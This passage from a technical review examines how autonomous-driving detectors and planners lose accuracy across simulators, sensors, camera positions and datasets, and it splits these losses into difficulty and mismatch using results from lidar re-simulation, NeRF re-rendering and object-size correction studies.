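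They also changed the car's angle in four scenes where oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pull out around an obstacle. At the original angle, the model correctly planned to wait. When the car was rotated by about 10 to 15 degrees, the model planned to drive on at normal speed, although the traffic had not changed. The rule-based driver that produced the training examples pulls out only when the road is clear, so in those examples a turned car almost always means a clear road. The model learned to use the car's angle instead of the traffic to decide whether to go.

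Distance had a similar effect. The model planned a safe path around roadworks from a moderate distance, but when the team moved the car closer, the model did not steer more sharply and its path ran into the obstacle. In another scene, where a parked car was about to pull out, the model slowed as the distance shrank to 6 m, but at shorter distances it planned to drive at 36 km/h. Gerstenecker and colleagues trace these failures to training examples that contain few variations in timing, distance and steering, which better sensors would not fix.

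### Does the simulator get the effect right?

A simulator can look unrealistic and still correctly measure a factor's effect on a driving model. If its flaws lower the scores with and without the factor by the same amount, subtracting one score from the other cancels them out. The result is wrong when the flaws make the factor more or less harmful than it is in reality.

Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, compared reality and simulation with the same scenarios in both. They took lidar recordings from autonomous race cars in Las Vegas and used the cars' GPS tracks to replay the drives in a 3D model of the circuit. They then trained PointRCNN five times on each version and tested it on both. The average AP scores, at the strict overlap of 0.7, were:

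| Training data | Tested on simulation | Tested on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 96.8 | 38.2 |
| Real data | 62.5 | 52.0 |

The source drop from simulation to reality is 58.6 points, of which 44.9 are difficulty loss and 13.7 are mismatch loss. Much of the difficulty may come from the real labels, which the team generated automatically from GPS positions. Some boxes are visibly out of place. When the required overlap is lowered to 0.5, the difficulty loss shrinks to 23.0 points, as we would expect if misplaced boxes were part of the problem.

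In the same experiment, distance reduces accuracy much less in simulation than in reality. For detectors trained and tested on the same kind of data, moving from cars within 33 m to cars 67 to 100 m away lowers AP by about 10 points in simulation (from 99.9 to 89.5) but by 74 points in reality (from 90.4 to 16.3). Some of the extra loss in reality comes from poorer labels at long range, but the real point clouds also become so noisy that the shape of the car is barely recognizable. A test of wide and narrow roads in this simulator could therefore badly underestimate the effect of distance.

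Huch and colleagues also changed the simulator one feature at a time. Adding random errors of about 2 cm to the measured distances raised the simulation-trained detector's score on real data from 38.2 to 41.6, recovering about a quarter of the mismatch loss. Removing 20% of the points at random lowered the score to 37.6, but that change is within the variation between training runs. Most of the mismatch loss therefore has some other cause.

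The effect of testing on simulated data also depends on the detector. The PointRCNN trained on real data gained 10.6 points, but a PointPillars detector trained on the same real data fell from 41.1 to 20.7.

For closed-loop driving, the evidence comes from a small model car. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran two driving systems on indoor tracks and in a matching simulator. One steers directly from camera images, and the other detects obstacles with lidar and then plans a path. In a third setup, called mixed reality, the real car drove with virtual objects blended into its sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

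| System | Test | Simulation | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera | obstacles at and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera | new room and track | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar | obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar | obstacles at and after a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
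| Lidar | new room and track | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For the camera system, moving the obstacles to the bend causes failure every time in the simulator and the new room is harmless, but the opposite happened with the real car. For the lidar system, the simulator misses the effect of the bend. There were few runs, but a constant offset between simulation and reality could not produce this pattern.

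Two further tests point to the sensor data as the cause. The camera system still failed all five runs at the bend when it steered the real car but received simulated images, so realistic movement alone did not help. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the lidar system's planner the true obstacle positions, the real car completed all eight runs at the bend. Perception errors caused these failures, whereas PlanT 2.0 fails even with true positions; the stage that fails depends on the system and the scene.

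The camera system was trained only on real images, which probably explains its failures in simulation. The Fail2Drive models were trained in CARLA, so unfamiliar graphics do not explain their performance losses. However, their reliance on cones or signs may result from the limited variety of roadworks in CARLA. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore limit their claims to simulation.

One way to reduce the problem is to build the simulated scene from a real place. *Mind the domain gap* (Duc, Lai and colleagues, 2025) used detailed 3D city models to compare real and simulated lidar data from the same streets. It found that a model that classifies lidar points kept its performance when simulated data replaced half of the real training data. That is encouraging for training, but it does not show that tests in the simulator would correctly measure the effect of rain or a narrower street.

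A tester can also keep the real recording and change only the factor of interest, as mixed reality does with obstacles. Generative models can edit the weather or light in real footage, but the tester then has to check that the edit leaves the cars and lane markings where they were, since otherwise more than one factor changes. Edited footage can't respond to the model's steering, so it suits tests of perception better than tests of driving. Simulators that rebuild real scenes with neural rendering allow closed-loop driving, but Bulat and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for the many repeated runs that their method needs.

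## Recreating the same scenes with a different sensor

Sensors are hard to compare on the road because the same traffic never occurs twice. Richter and colleagues got around this by mounting two kinds of lidar on one roof, but a company that changes its sensors has already recorded most of its data with the old ones. Re-simulation can convert those recordings into simulated data from the new sensor. The cars stay in the same places, so the old labels still apply.

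A tester can re-simulate the training data as well as the test data. This gives all four scores in the train-by-test table, so the tester can split the sensor's effect into difficulty and mismatch.

### Three ways to change the sensor

The simplest method is to delete lidar beams. The tester can identify which beam produced each point by sorting the scan's points by vertical angle. Keeping every second beam turns a 64-beam scan into a 32-beam scan, and keeping every fourth gives 16 beams. All remaining points are real measurements, but deletion cannot add beams, widen the vertical field of view or move the sensor.

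Ray casting can do all three, within the limits of what the original sensor saw. Fang and colleagues first work out the directions in which the new lidar fires, using a few of its real scans. They divide each point's coordinates by its distance from the sensor,

(*x*, *y*, *z*) / √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)

which leaves only the direction. Some pulses never return, so they merge the directions from many scans and remove duplicates. For the scene, they use precise scans of real streets and add computer models of cars, pedestrians and other road users. They then project everything onto the six faces of a cube around the sensor and store the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. To simulate a scan, they look up the distance for each ray and place a point there. One cube can serve several lidars at once.

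*PCGen* (Li, Ren and Liu, 2022) builds the whole scene from recorded points. It uses the labelled boxes to cut the road users out of each scan, merges the remaining points from the whole drive into a dense background, and merges each road user's points separately. Merged scans never line up perfectly, so a wall becomes a thick layer of points. For each simulated ray, the method averages the points in the nearest layer, giving more weight to those closest to the ray. A small neural network then estimates whether a real lidar would have received an echo, given the distance, the angle at which the ray hits the surface and the strength of the reflection. The method deletes points for which an echo is unlikely.

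Simulating a camera requires a model of the scene's appearance as well as its shape. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that predicts the colour and density at any point in a scene. Training adjusts the network until images rendered from the original camera positions match the recorded ones. The tester can then render the scene from a new position. Embacher and colleagues train one NeRF model per scene, with separate parts for the surroundings, the sky and the moving objects, which they track with labelled boxes. Training takes about 1.5 hours per scene, or roughly 1,270 hours for the 850 scenes in their dataset if run one after another.

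### Six lidars in identical scenes

Fang and colleagues used ray casting to build LiDAR-CS, which contains the same 14,000 scenes recorded by each of six lidars. Four are Velodyne models with 16, 32, 64 and 128 beams, one is the 40-beam lidar of the ONCE dataset, and one is a group of Livox sensors with an irregular scan pattern. All sit 2 m above the ground, and each scene has the same labels for every lidar. Half the scenes are for training and half for testing.

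The detector CenterPoint scores 78.0 mAP when trained and tested with 64 beams. Its score falls to 27.7 when tested with 16 beams, a drop of 50.3 points. A version trained with 16 beams scores 47.6 on the same test. The difficulty loss is therefore 30.4 points (78.0 − 47.6) and the mismatch loss is 19.9 (47.6 − 27.7). Retraining with 16 beams would recover about two fifths of the drop, and the rest would remain for this detector because the lidar is sparser.

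The same calculation for all five detectors gives the following losses for the move from 64 to 16 beams.

| Detector | 64-beam training, 64-beam test | 64-beam training, 16-beam test | 16-beam training, 16-beam test | Difficulty loss | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 64.2 | 26.4 | 39.7 | 24.5 | 13.3 |
| SECOND | 67.3 | 23.0 | 39.1 | 28.2 | 16.1 |
| PointRCNN | 41.7 | 21.7 | 37.5 | 4.2 | 15.7 |
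| PV-RCNN | 72.0 | 27.5 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 18.8 |
| CenterPoint | 78.0 | 27.7 | 47.6 | 30.4 | 19.9 |

PointRCNN loses little to difficulty because it gains little from a dense lidar. The mismatch losses are more similar, ranging from 13 to 20 points. They also depend on the object, with CenterPoint losing about 18 points to mismatch for cars and 26 for trucks.

The number of beams does not fully describe this factor. CenterPoint trained with the 64-beam lidar scores 76.9 on data from the 40-beam lidar, almost the same as the 77.2 of a version trained on that data. Fang and colleagues explain that the two lidars spread their beams over similar vertical angles. The loss also depends on which sensor is used for training and which for testing. On 64-beam data, CenterPoint trained with 16 beams scores 60.6 points lower than CenterPoint trained with 64, three times the mismatch loss when a 64-beam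 model is tested on 16-beam data.

Deleting beams can also correct for the sensor difference. Fang and colleagues matched each beam of the target lidar to the source beam with the nearest angle, then deleted the unmatched source beams from the training data. This raised PV-RCNN's score on the 16-beam lidar from 27.5 to 44.9, compared with 46.3 for a detector trained on that lidar's own data. The share recovered is the gain from a correction divided by the gap between the uncorrected model and a target-trained one. It is 17.4 / 18.8, or 92%, for the 16-beam lidar and 91% for the 32-beam lidar.

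ST3D, an adaptation method that trains on randomly resized objects and on the detector's own predictions, changed the scores by half a point at most. Object sizes are identical for all six lidars, so correcting for size should have almost no effect.

LiDAR-CS uses simulated data for both training and testing, so a flaw that affects both may go unnoticed. For example, real lidars lose some echoes in every scan, and the number depends on the product. The mismatch share for CenterPoint is about two fifths, compared with the quarter that Richter and colleagues measured on a real car with a different pair of lidars.

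Researchers can also use identical scenes to change only part of a sensor system. In *S2S-Net*, Teufel, Gamerdinger and Bringmann (2025) studied simulated cars that share lidar data. They kept the tested car's own 64-beam lidar and changed the lidars on its partners. AP for cars, 50.0 before the change, rose to 52.9 with 32-beam partners and fell to 46.1 with partners whose lidars covered only a narrow angle. Without versions trained on these combinations, we can't tell how much of each change comes from difficulty and how much from mismatch, but they attribute the decrease to blind spots, which would be difficulty.

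### Deleting beams from real scans

Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, deleted beams from KITTI's real 64-beam scans to make 32-beam and 16-beam versions. They compared a detector trained on full scans, one trained on the sparser version and one trained on a mixture. The mixture left about half of the scans intact, kept every second beam in 30% of them and kept every fourth in 20%. The AP scores for PV-RCNN were:

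| Test data | Class | Full-scan training | Mixed training | Training on the test density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | Car | 77.6 | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| 32 beams | Pedestrian | 54.0 | 61.3 | 51.8 |
| 32 beams | Cyclist | 50.3 | 64.2 | 61.6 |
| 16 beams | Car | 54.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| 16 beams | Pedestrian | 27.1 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| 16 beams | Cyclist | 26.4 | 46.3 | 49.8 |

At 16 beams, mixed training recovers 94% of the mismatch loss for cars, 95% for pedestrians and 85% for cyclists. At 32 beams it recovers 133% for cars, which cannot be the share of the loss caused by the sensor because a share cannot exceed 100%. For pedestrians at 32 beams, full-scan training already beat 32-beam training, so there was no mismatch loss to recover, but mixed training still added 7.3 points. Training on each scene at several densities seems to help the detector in general, so the gain from a correction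 can exceed the effect of the factor it corrects.

The experiment is also somewhat circular. Eskandar and colleagues made the test data by deleting beams, so, as they acknowledge, training on scans with the same deletions has to work well. The experiment isolates density cleanly, but it doesn't show whether a thinned 64-beam scan resembles one from a real 16-beam lidar.

A harder test used two real lidars, with Waymo as the source and nuScenes as the target. The full-scan detector scored 20.4 for cars, mixed training raised this to 24.0, and a detector trained on nuScenes scored 37.9. Mixed training closed only 21% of the gap. Eskandar and colleagues attribute this to the field of view, since the Waymo lidar covers vertical angles from −17.6° to 2.4° and the nuScenes lidar covers −30° to 10°. That is plausible because deleting beams cannot widen the view. But the cities and labelling rules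 also differ, so the lidar may not account for all of the remaining 79%.

Their other experiments help explain why density matters. Most of the detectors divide space into small boxes called voxels and skip the empty ones. With fewer beams, more voxels in a vertical column are empty, so the detector receives a different pattern even from the same car. Taller voxels should reduce this effect, and they raised scores on 16-beam data by 3 to 7 mAP, while scores on full scans changed by only 2 to 3. Sparser scans mainly caused missed objects, while moving to another region mainly caused false detections.

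Unlike the LiDAR-CS detectors, every detector trained on 16-beam KITTI scans did better on full scans than on 16-beam ones. Deleting beams keeps the field of view fixed, whereas the LiDAR-CS sensors also differ in their vertical angles.

### Moving the cameras

Embacher and colleagues took their SUV and subcompact views from CamShift, a dataset they built in CARLA to isolate camera position. Both sets of six cameras sit on the same simulated car and record at the same time, with the same lenses and image resolution. The subcompact cameras sit lower than the SUV cameras and are 90 cm closer together from front to back and 20 cm closer from left to right.

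The lower cameras make the task slightly harder because nearby cars hide more of the road. This difficulty loss averages about 3.5 mAP for detectors trained and tested on the same set of cameras. The mismatch loss averages 18.5 mAP but varies widely between detectors. The scores below are all for tests on the original subcompact images.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact views | Trained on SUV views | Mismatch loss | Trained on re-rendered views | Share recovered |
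|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 16.4 | 43.1 | 82% |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 28.7 | 35.1 | 70% |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 35.4 | 44.8 | 78% |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 12.5 | 29.5 | 1% |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 7.8 | 50.6 | 23% |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 10.3 | 52.1 | 13% |

The two BEVFormer versions lose the least. They start from fixed points on a map of the surroundings and use the known camera positions to calculate where each point appears in the images. Embacher and colleagues suggest that this makes them less dependent on the training cameras. PETR and StreamPETR start from a set of possible objects whose positions they adjust step by step, and these adjustments seem to overfit to the training cameras. StreamPETR also uses earlier frames, but this does not make it more robust.

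The detectors in the "re-rendered" column were trained on subcompact views that NeRFs generated from the SUV training images. This is the same kind of correction as deleting beams, but here we know in advance how much of the loss it should recover. Camera position is the only difference between the two sets of original images, so it causes all of the mismatch loss for every detector, and a perfect re-simulation would recover 100% of it.

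The actual result is 78% for StreamPETR and about 1% for BEVDet, which gains 0.1 of its 12.5 points. If the two sets of images had come from different cities, a tester might have wrongly concluded from this that camera position hardly affects BEVDet and looked for the cause in the roads or the traffic.

### The cost of the re-rendering itself

Re-rendering moves the camera, but it also replaces the original images with rendered ones, which are blurrier and contain artefacts. This loss of image quality can hide the benefit of moving the camera.

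As a rendering control, the tester re-renders the original views without moving the cameras, so any loss must come from the rendering. When Embacher and colleagues trained and tested detectors on re-rendered images from the same camera set, the detectors lost 5.1 mAP on average compared with training and testing on the original images. BEVDet's loss was typical, at 5.9 points for the SUV views.

But the detectors in the table above were trained on re-rendered images and tested on original ones, so the control should be too. For the SUV cameras, five of the detectors lose between 3.9 and 5.6 points in this version of the control, while BEVDet loses 19.6, falling from 44.2 to 24.6. BEVDet can learn from rendered images and detect objects in them, but what it learns carries over poorly to the originals. This may be because it has to estimate the distance of each part of an image before placing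 it on the map, and rendering may alter the cues it uses.

As a rough correction, we can add the control loss to the gain from re-rendering. This assumes that rendering does equal harm at both camera positions.

| Detector | Mismatch loss | Gain from re-rendering | Loss in the control | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 16.4 | 13.4 | 3.9 | 105% |
| PETR | 28.7 | 20.2 | 5.6 | 90% |
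| StreamPETR | 35.4 | 27.5 | 4.5 | 90% |
| BEVDet | 12.5 | 0.1 | 19.6 | 158% |
| BEVFormer-S | 7.8 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76% |
| BEVFormer | 10.3 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 60% |

The five detectors other than BEVDet together recover 65% of their mismatch loss before the correction and 88% after it, much closer to the true 100%. For BEVDet, the correction changes the estimate from far too low to far too high. Its control loss exceeds the effect being measured, so the experiment can't give a useful estimate for it. The BEVFormer versions have a milder form of the same problem, since their loss from rendering is about half their loss from the camera move.

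A better design would avoid the correction by training one detector on re-rendered SUV views and another on re-rendered subcompact views, then testing both on the original subcompact images. Both would have learned from rendered images, so the difference between their results would mostly reflect camera position. CamShift's published results include the second detector but not the first.

Re-rendering did help BEVDet place objects more accurately. Among the objects it found in the subcompact images, the average position error was 0.62 m after training on original subcompact views and 1.05 m after training on SUV views. Training on re-rendered views reduced it to 0.77 m, which recovers 65% of the added error. However, the rendering lowered mAP by about as much as the corrected viewpoint raised it.

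### The same check with real lidars

CamShift's scenes are simulated, so its original images lack the blur and calibration errors of real cameras. Li and colleagues ran a comparable test on real lidar data from Waymo's cars, which carry a long-range lidar on the roof and smaller ones around the body, all recording at once. They used the roof lidar's scans to simulate scans from the side lidars, trained CenterPoint on the simulated scans and tested it on real side-lidar data.

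| Training data | mAP at 0.5 overlap | mAP at 0.7 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Real roof lidar | 62.3 | 32.4 |
| Re-simulated side lidars, every ray returns | 62.0 | 28.3 |
| Re-simulated side lidars, missing echoes modelled | 77.0 | 36.1 |
| Real side lidars | 85.3 | 52.8 |

Ray casting alone recovers nothing, although the rays have the right origins and directions. The simulation includes many echoes that the real side lidars miss. Removing unlikely echoes raised the share recovered to 64%, but with the stricter overlap it is only 18%. The re-simulated data are apparently good enough for finding a car but not for measuring its box precisely, so the estimated importance of the sensor depends on the metric.

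Even the 64% needs a qualification, because the network that predicts missing echoes learned from a tenth of the real side-lidar data. A detector trained directly on that tenth scored 75.2, only 1.8 points less. When the tenth was instead drawn at random from the whole dataset, direct training scored 83.8, and training on re-simulated data first scored 83.0. A team that can label a varied sample from the new sensor may therefore not need re-simulation to build a good detector, but could still use it to find out how much the sensor contributes to a drop in performance.

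As a rendering control, Li and colleagues also re-simulated the roof lidar from its own position, with missing echoes modelled. Training on the result lowered the score by 1.7 points at the looser overlap threshold and 3.3 at the stricter one. For the side lidars, the remaining gaps are 8.3 and 16.8 points. The control understates the error at a new position because the side lidars see some surfaces that the roof lidar never recorded, and re-simulating the roof lidar's own scans does not test how well the method fills them in.

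### How far the sensor can move

Checking a view re-rendered from a new position requires a recording from a real sensor at that position. *WayveScenes101* (Zürn, Gladkov and colleagues, 2024) provides 101 driving scenes from London and the San Francisco Bay Area for this purpose, including scenes with glare and sudden changes of exposure. Four cameras supply the training images, and a fifth, about 0.9 to 1.2 m from the two nearest ones, records the real images against which the rendered ones are compared.

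*MV2* (Dharavath, Mukkamala and colleagues, 2026) tests larger camera moves. They filmed the same traffic from a car, a scooter in another lane and a drone. They evaluated several methods based on Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs and renders faster than a NeRF. They measured image quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a drop of 3 decibels means the squared error per pixel roughly doubles. The best method, PVG, scored 27.0 decibels for unseen frames from the car's own camera, 25.4 for a second camera on the same car and 20.2 for the scooter's view. For comparison, the scores of Embacher and colleagues' NeRFs fell from 28.4 to 25.5 decibels between the SUV and subcompact views.

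Moving objects are particularly hard to reconstruct. For the scooter's view, even with human-made masks marking exactly which pixels belonged to moving objects, PVG scored 21.7 decibels on those pixels and 24.3 on the whole image. This matters for attribution because many of the objects a detector has to find are moving.

*DriveSplat* (2025) shows how quickly the error grows as the camera moves farther. It uses the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of rendered and real images; lower scores are better. DriveSplat scored 35.8 when the camera moved 1 m, 50.0 at 2 m and 149.3 at 5 m. Four competing methods scored between 149.6 and 155.9 at 5 m, so DriveSplat's advantage had almost disappeared. Re-rendering therefore looks usable for moving a camera within one car or between cars of similar size, but risky for moving it from a car to a tall truck.

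These tests measure image quality, so they can't replace a test of detection. All six CamShift detectors received re-rendered images of the same quality, yet one lost 3.9 points in the control and another lost 19.6. A tester needs to run the control with the specific detector being studied.

*Instant LiDAR* (2026) runs a detector on re-simulated lidar scans. It builds a Gaussian model of each Waymo scene and tests a fixed CenterPoint detector on scans from the original sensor position and from 3 m to the left. No real scan exists from the second position, so the test compares the detections with the original boxes and keeps their original difficulty ratings. A car visible from the first position but hidden from the second still counts as a miss. A lower score could therefore come from poor reconstruction, a worse view or a detector that wasn't trained on scans from the new position.

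Generative models offer more freedom but less control. *Into the LidarVerse* (2026) describes one model that produces 32-, 64- or 128-beam scans from the same road map, depending on a sensor setting. The model learned this setting from several datasets, each with its own lidar, so changing it may also change other things that differ between the datasets, such as typical traffic. As with edited footage, a tester would first have to check that the cars keep their positions and sizes.

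### Two fleets in one country

Data from real fleets has no rendering error, but the scenes differ between fleets. The taxi and bus used by Tanaka and colleagues drove in the same region, and their data was labelled under the same rules. Even so, the scores for individual classes suggest that the mismatch loss of 8.9 points is not simply the effect of the lidar layout. When the team continued training the taxi detector on a tenth of the bus-fleet data, almost four fifths of the gain in mAP came from detecting other buses, for which AP rose from 36.4 to 70.9. AP rose only from 72.0 to 73.7 for cars and from 45.0 to 46.7 for trucks, and it fell slightly for pedestrians.

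A new lidar layout should also change how trucks appear, since they are about as large as buses. The taxi fleet may have recorded too few buses, or too few kinds of bus. The team also found that adding the bus-fleet recordings to the taxi's training data raised the AP for buses on the taxi's lidar from 49.7 to 66.4, while the AP for cars stayed at 74.8. The extra examples helped even though the lidar layout had not changed, so part of the 8.9 points probably comes from differences in the traffic each fleet recorded. Re-simulating the taxi's scans with the bus's lidar layout would separate the effect of the layout from that of the traffic, because the number and kinds of buses would stay the same.

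## Correcting object size in real-world lidar detection

Re-simulation changes the sensor and keeps the cars the same, but a tester with real recordings can change the size of the cars, either in the training scenes or in the boxes the detector predicts. Wang and colleagues tried both on five datasets (KITTI, Argoverse, nuScenes, Lyft and Waymo) and concluded that differences in car size explain most of the drop in accuracy between datasets. Size clearly matters in their results, but how much it appears to matter depends heavily on the correction method.

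### Cars found but badly boxed

Wang and colleagues tested whether the detectors were missing cars or drawing poor boxes around them. They ran PointRCNN detectors trained on each of the five datasets on KITTI and gradually lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes from 0.7. The scores rose immediately and levelled off below 0.4, where the detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. Those detectors were finding the German cars, so most of their drop in score came from inaccurate boxes.

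A predicted box can have the wrong centre, heading or size. To isolate the effect of size, the team took every predicted box that overlapped a real car by more than 0.2 and gave it that car's labelled length, width and height, keeping the heading and the centre of the box's base the same. This true-size substitution needs a label for every target car, so it is useful for diagnosing the problem but not for fixing it in practice. For the KITTI-trained detector on Waymo data, it raised AP from 12.3 to 63.0. A Waymo-trained detector scores 67.9, so the substitution recovered 50.7 points of the 55.6-point gap, or 91%.

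That calculation overstates the effect of size errors because it corrects only one of the two detectors. The Waymo-trained detector also misjudges the size of some Waymo cars, and giving it the true sizes raises its score from 67.9 to 74.4. Correcting both detectors shrinks the gap between them from 55.6 points to 11.4, so size errors account for 79% of the mismatch loss. The table gives the share calculated both ways for all transfers from and to KITTI, on the medium-difficulty test.

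| Transfer | Uncorrected AP | AP with true sizes | Target-trained AP | Target-trained AP with true sizes | Share recovered | Share with both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to Argoverse | 22.3 | 50.9 | 44.2 | 60.1 | 131% | 58% |
| KITTI to nuScenes | 8.3 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 25.4 | 77% | 44% |
| KITTI to Lyft | 33.7 | 54.3 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 65% | 60% |
| KITTI to Waymo | 12.3 | 63.0 | 67.9 | 74.4 | 91% | 79% |
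| Argoverse to KITTI | 31.4 | 51.0 | 68.9 | 72.6 | 52% | 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 10.7 | 47.3 | 68.9 | 72.6 | 63% | 57% |
| Lyft to KITTI | 34.3 | 49.4 | 68.9 | 72.6 | 44% | 33% |
| Waymo to KITTI | 13.2 | 60.6 | 68.9 | 72.6 | 85% | 78% |

Correcting both detectors matters most when cars in the two datasets are already similar in size. Cars in nuScenes and Argoverse have the same average width and differ on average by only 4 cm in height and 13 cm in length. Giving the nuScenes-trained detector the true sizes still raises its score on Argoverse from 17.1 to 36.2, which closes 70% of the gap with the Argoverse-trained detector. But true sizes also help the Argoverse-trained detector, and when both are corrected, the share of the gap closed falls to 12%.

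The second version of the share still measures errors in predicted size, whatever their cause. A detector trained on sparse lidar data may predict size poorly even when the cars are the same.

Size also matters less for distant cars. From Waymo to KITTI, correcting boxes to their true sizes closes 87% of the gap for cars within 30 m, 69% between 30 and 50 m, and 30% between 50 and 70 m. At long range the lidar returns few points, so missed cars and misplaced boxes probably account for more of the loss.

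Wang and colleagues ran the substitution only on PointRCNN, which resamples every scene to the same number of lidar points and so removes part of the difference between sensors before detection starts. Their other detector, PIXOR, does not resample its input. In a test that compared only the boxes' outlines from above, a Waymo-trained PIXOR scored 10.0 on KITTI, and 23.8 when the team resampled its input in the same way. Size might therefore explain a smaller part of the drop for PIXOR than for PointRCNN.

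### Other ways to correct the same factor

The team also tried two corrections that need only the average length, width and height of cars in the target dataset. The first, statistical normalization, changes the training data. For example, the average car in Waymo is 91 cm longer, 49 cm wider and 26 cm taller than in KITTI, so the method enlarges every labelled KITTI car by these amounts and stretches the lidar points inside its box to fit. The detector then continues training on the altered scenes. The second, output transformation, adds the same differences to every predicted box and requires no further training.

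| Transfer | AP, resized training cars | Share recovered | AP, resized predictions | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to Argoverse | 38.2 | 73% | 7.9 | −66% |
| KITTI to nuScenes | 16.4 | 63% | 6.8 | −12% |
| KITTI to Lyft | 53.1 | 61% | 17.8 | −50% |
| KITTI to Waymo | 49.4 | 67% | 13.1 | 1% |
| Argoverse to KITTI | 40.5 | 24% | 7.3 | −64% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 31.0 | 35% | 27.3 | 29% |
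| Lyft to KITTI | 57.9 | 68% | 5.6 | −83% |
| Waymo to KITTI | 47.1 | 61% | 3.7 | −17% |

A tester who had only the resized predictions would conclude that size accounts for almost none of the drop from KITTI to Waymo. Wang and colleagues explain that the detector already adapts a little to the cars it detects, so adding the full difference between the datasets' average car sizes over-corrects. Suppose the detector has already made three quarters of the adjustment from the KITTI average for an average Waymo car. With the right centre and heading, its box overlaps the true one by 0.86. Adding the full difference makes the box too large and reduces the overlap to 0.67, just below the threshold.

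Most of the over-correction seems to be in height. When the test compares only outlines from above, resizing the predictions raises the KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo from 43.9 to 69.1, closing 60% of the gap. The benefit almost disappears when height counts too, probably because the lidar points show how high a car's roof is, so the detector was already predicting height fairly well.

From Lyft to KITTI, resizing the training cars gives a higher score (57.9) than true-size substitution (49.4), even though substitution makes the sizes exactly right. Retraining must therefore improve something else, and the position of the box is a good candidate. If the lidar captures only the back of a car and the detector predicts a length that is 91 cm too long, it places the centre about 46 cm too far forward. True-size substitution shortens the box but doesn't move the centre. For an average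 KITTI car, this offset alone reduces the overlap to 0.79. True-size substitution can therefore understate the effect of size, because it doesn't correct the position errors that a wrong size causes.

Wang and colleagues also continued training the KITTI detector on ten labelled Waymo scenes, which raised its score to 55.3 and closed 77% of the gap. This works better than resizing the training cars, but it does little to identify the cause of the gap, because the ten scenes reflect Waymo's sensors, streets and labelling rules as well as its car sizes.

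*ST3D* (2021) repeated statistical normalization with PV-RCNN and SECOND-IoU, a version of the detector SECOND that also estimates how well its boxes fit. The method recovered 69% of the gap from Waymo to KITTI for both detectors, close to the 61% for PointRCNN. It recovered only 27% from nuScenes to KITTI for PV-RCNN and 6% for SECOND-IoU. Waymo and nuScenes serve as a control because their average car dimensions differ by less than 8%. The method recovered 5% and 8% there, as we would expect if it mainly corrects size.

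Correcting for object size doesn't require knowing the target sizes. *ST3D* also resized the training cars at random, which raised SECOND-IoU's score from 27.5 to 54.7 and recovered 59% of the gap from Waymo to KITTI. But this correction has side effects, much as re-rendering did for cameras. When Eskandar and colleagues applied it to SECOND, the score on KITTI rose from 16.4 to 41.9, but the score on Waymo fell from 57.4 to 49.0 and the score on nuScenes fell from 18.7 to 14.1. The nuScenes result would give size a negative share, although the drop comes from harm done by the correction.

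### Changing the anchor

Many detectors start from anchors, which are preset boxes placed at regular positions across the scene. The network identifies which anchors are near an object, then predicts how to move, turn and resize them. Engineers usually make the anchors close to the average size of the training objects. *Multimodal 3D Object Detection on Unseen Domains* (2024), for example, uses car anchors of 3.9 by 1.6 by 1.56 m for KITTI and 4.7 by 2.1 by 1.7 m for Waymo.

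In SECOND, the network outputs a number *t* for each dimension, and the predicted length is

predicted length = anchor length × *e*^*t*

with the same formula for width and height. A tester can therefore shrink every box by 10% after training by making the anchor 10% smaller.

Eskandar and colleagues adapted Waymo-trained detectors by tuning their anchor sizes on labelled target data. They tried several lengths, kept the best one, and then did the same for width and height. SECOND's score for cars rose from 16.4 to 66.8 on KITTI, but only from 18.7 to 21.3 on nuScenes. This fits the size explanation, since Waymo's cars are much larger than KITTI's and only slightly larger than those in nuScenes. When the team trained SECOND on cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, tuning the anchors for KITTI added 55.8 points for cars and 4.7 for pedestrians, which also fits because pedestrian size varies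 less between datasets.

The gain still doesn't measure the effect of size alone. The team chose the anchor on the same target data that it used for the final score, so the search may have corrected other errors that a different anchor happens to offset. The best anchor was also smaller than the training anchor even when the target cars were larger, though a correction for size alone should have made it larger. From nuScenes to Waymo, shrinking the anchor from 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79 m to 4.60 by 2.11 by 1.70 m raised SECOND's score from 21.0 to 22.2.

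One possible reason is that the anchor also affects position. SECOND scales a box's horizontal shift by the anchor's diagonal and its vertical shift by the anchor's height, so a smaller anchor moves the boxes as well as shrinking them. PointRCNN's result on nuScenes also suggests that something other than size is involved, because tuning the anchor raised its score from 1.3 to 14.3 even though nuScenes cars are nearly the same size as Waymo's.

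Matching the anchor to the average target car does not work either. Eskandar and colleagues trained SECOND on Waymo with an anchor of 3.9 by 1.6 by 1.56 m, almost exactly the size of an average KITTI car. It scored only 11.1 on KITTI, presumably because it had learned to enlarge this anchor to fit Waymo's cars. Reducing the length to 3.6 m raised the score to 24.6, then reducing the width to 1.3 m raised it to 65.0 and reducing the height to 1.5 m raised it to 68.2. Reducing the width brought the largest gain, although changing the dimensions in another order could give a different result.

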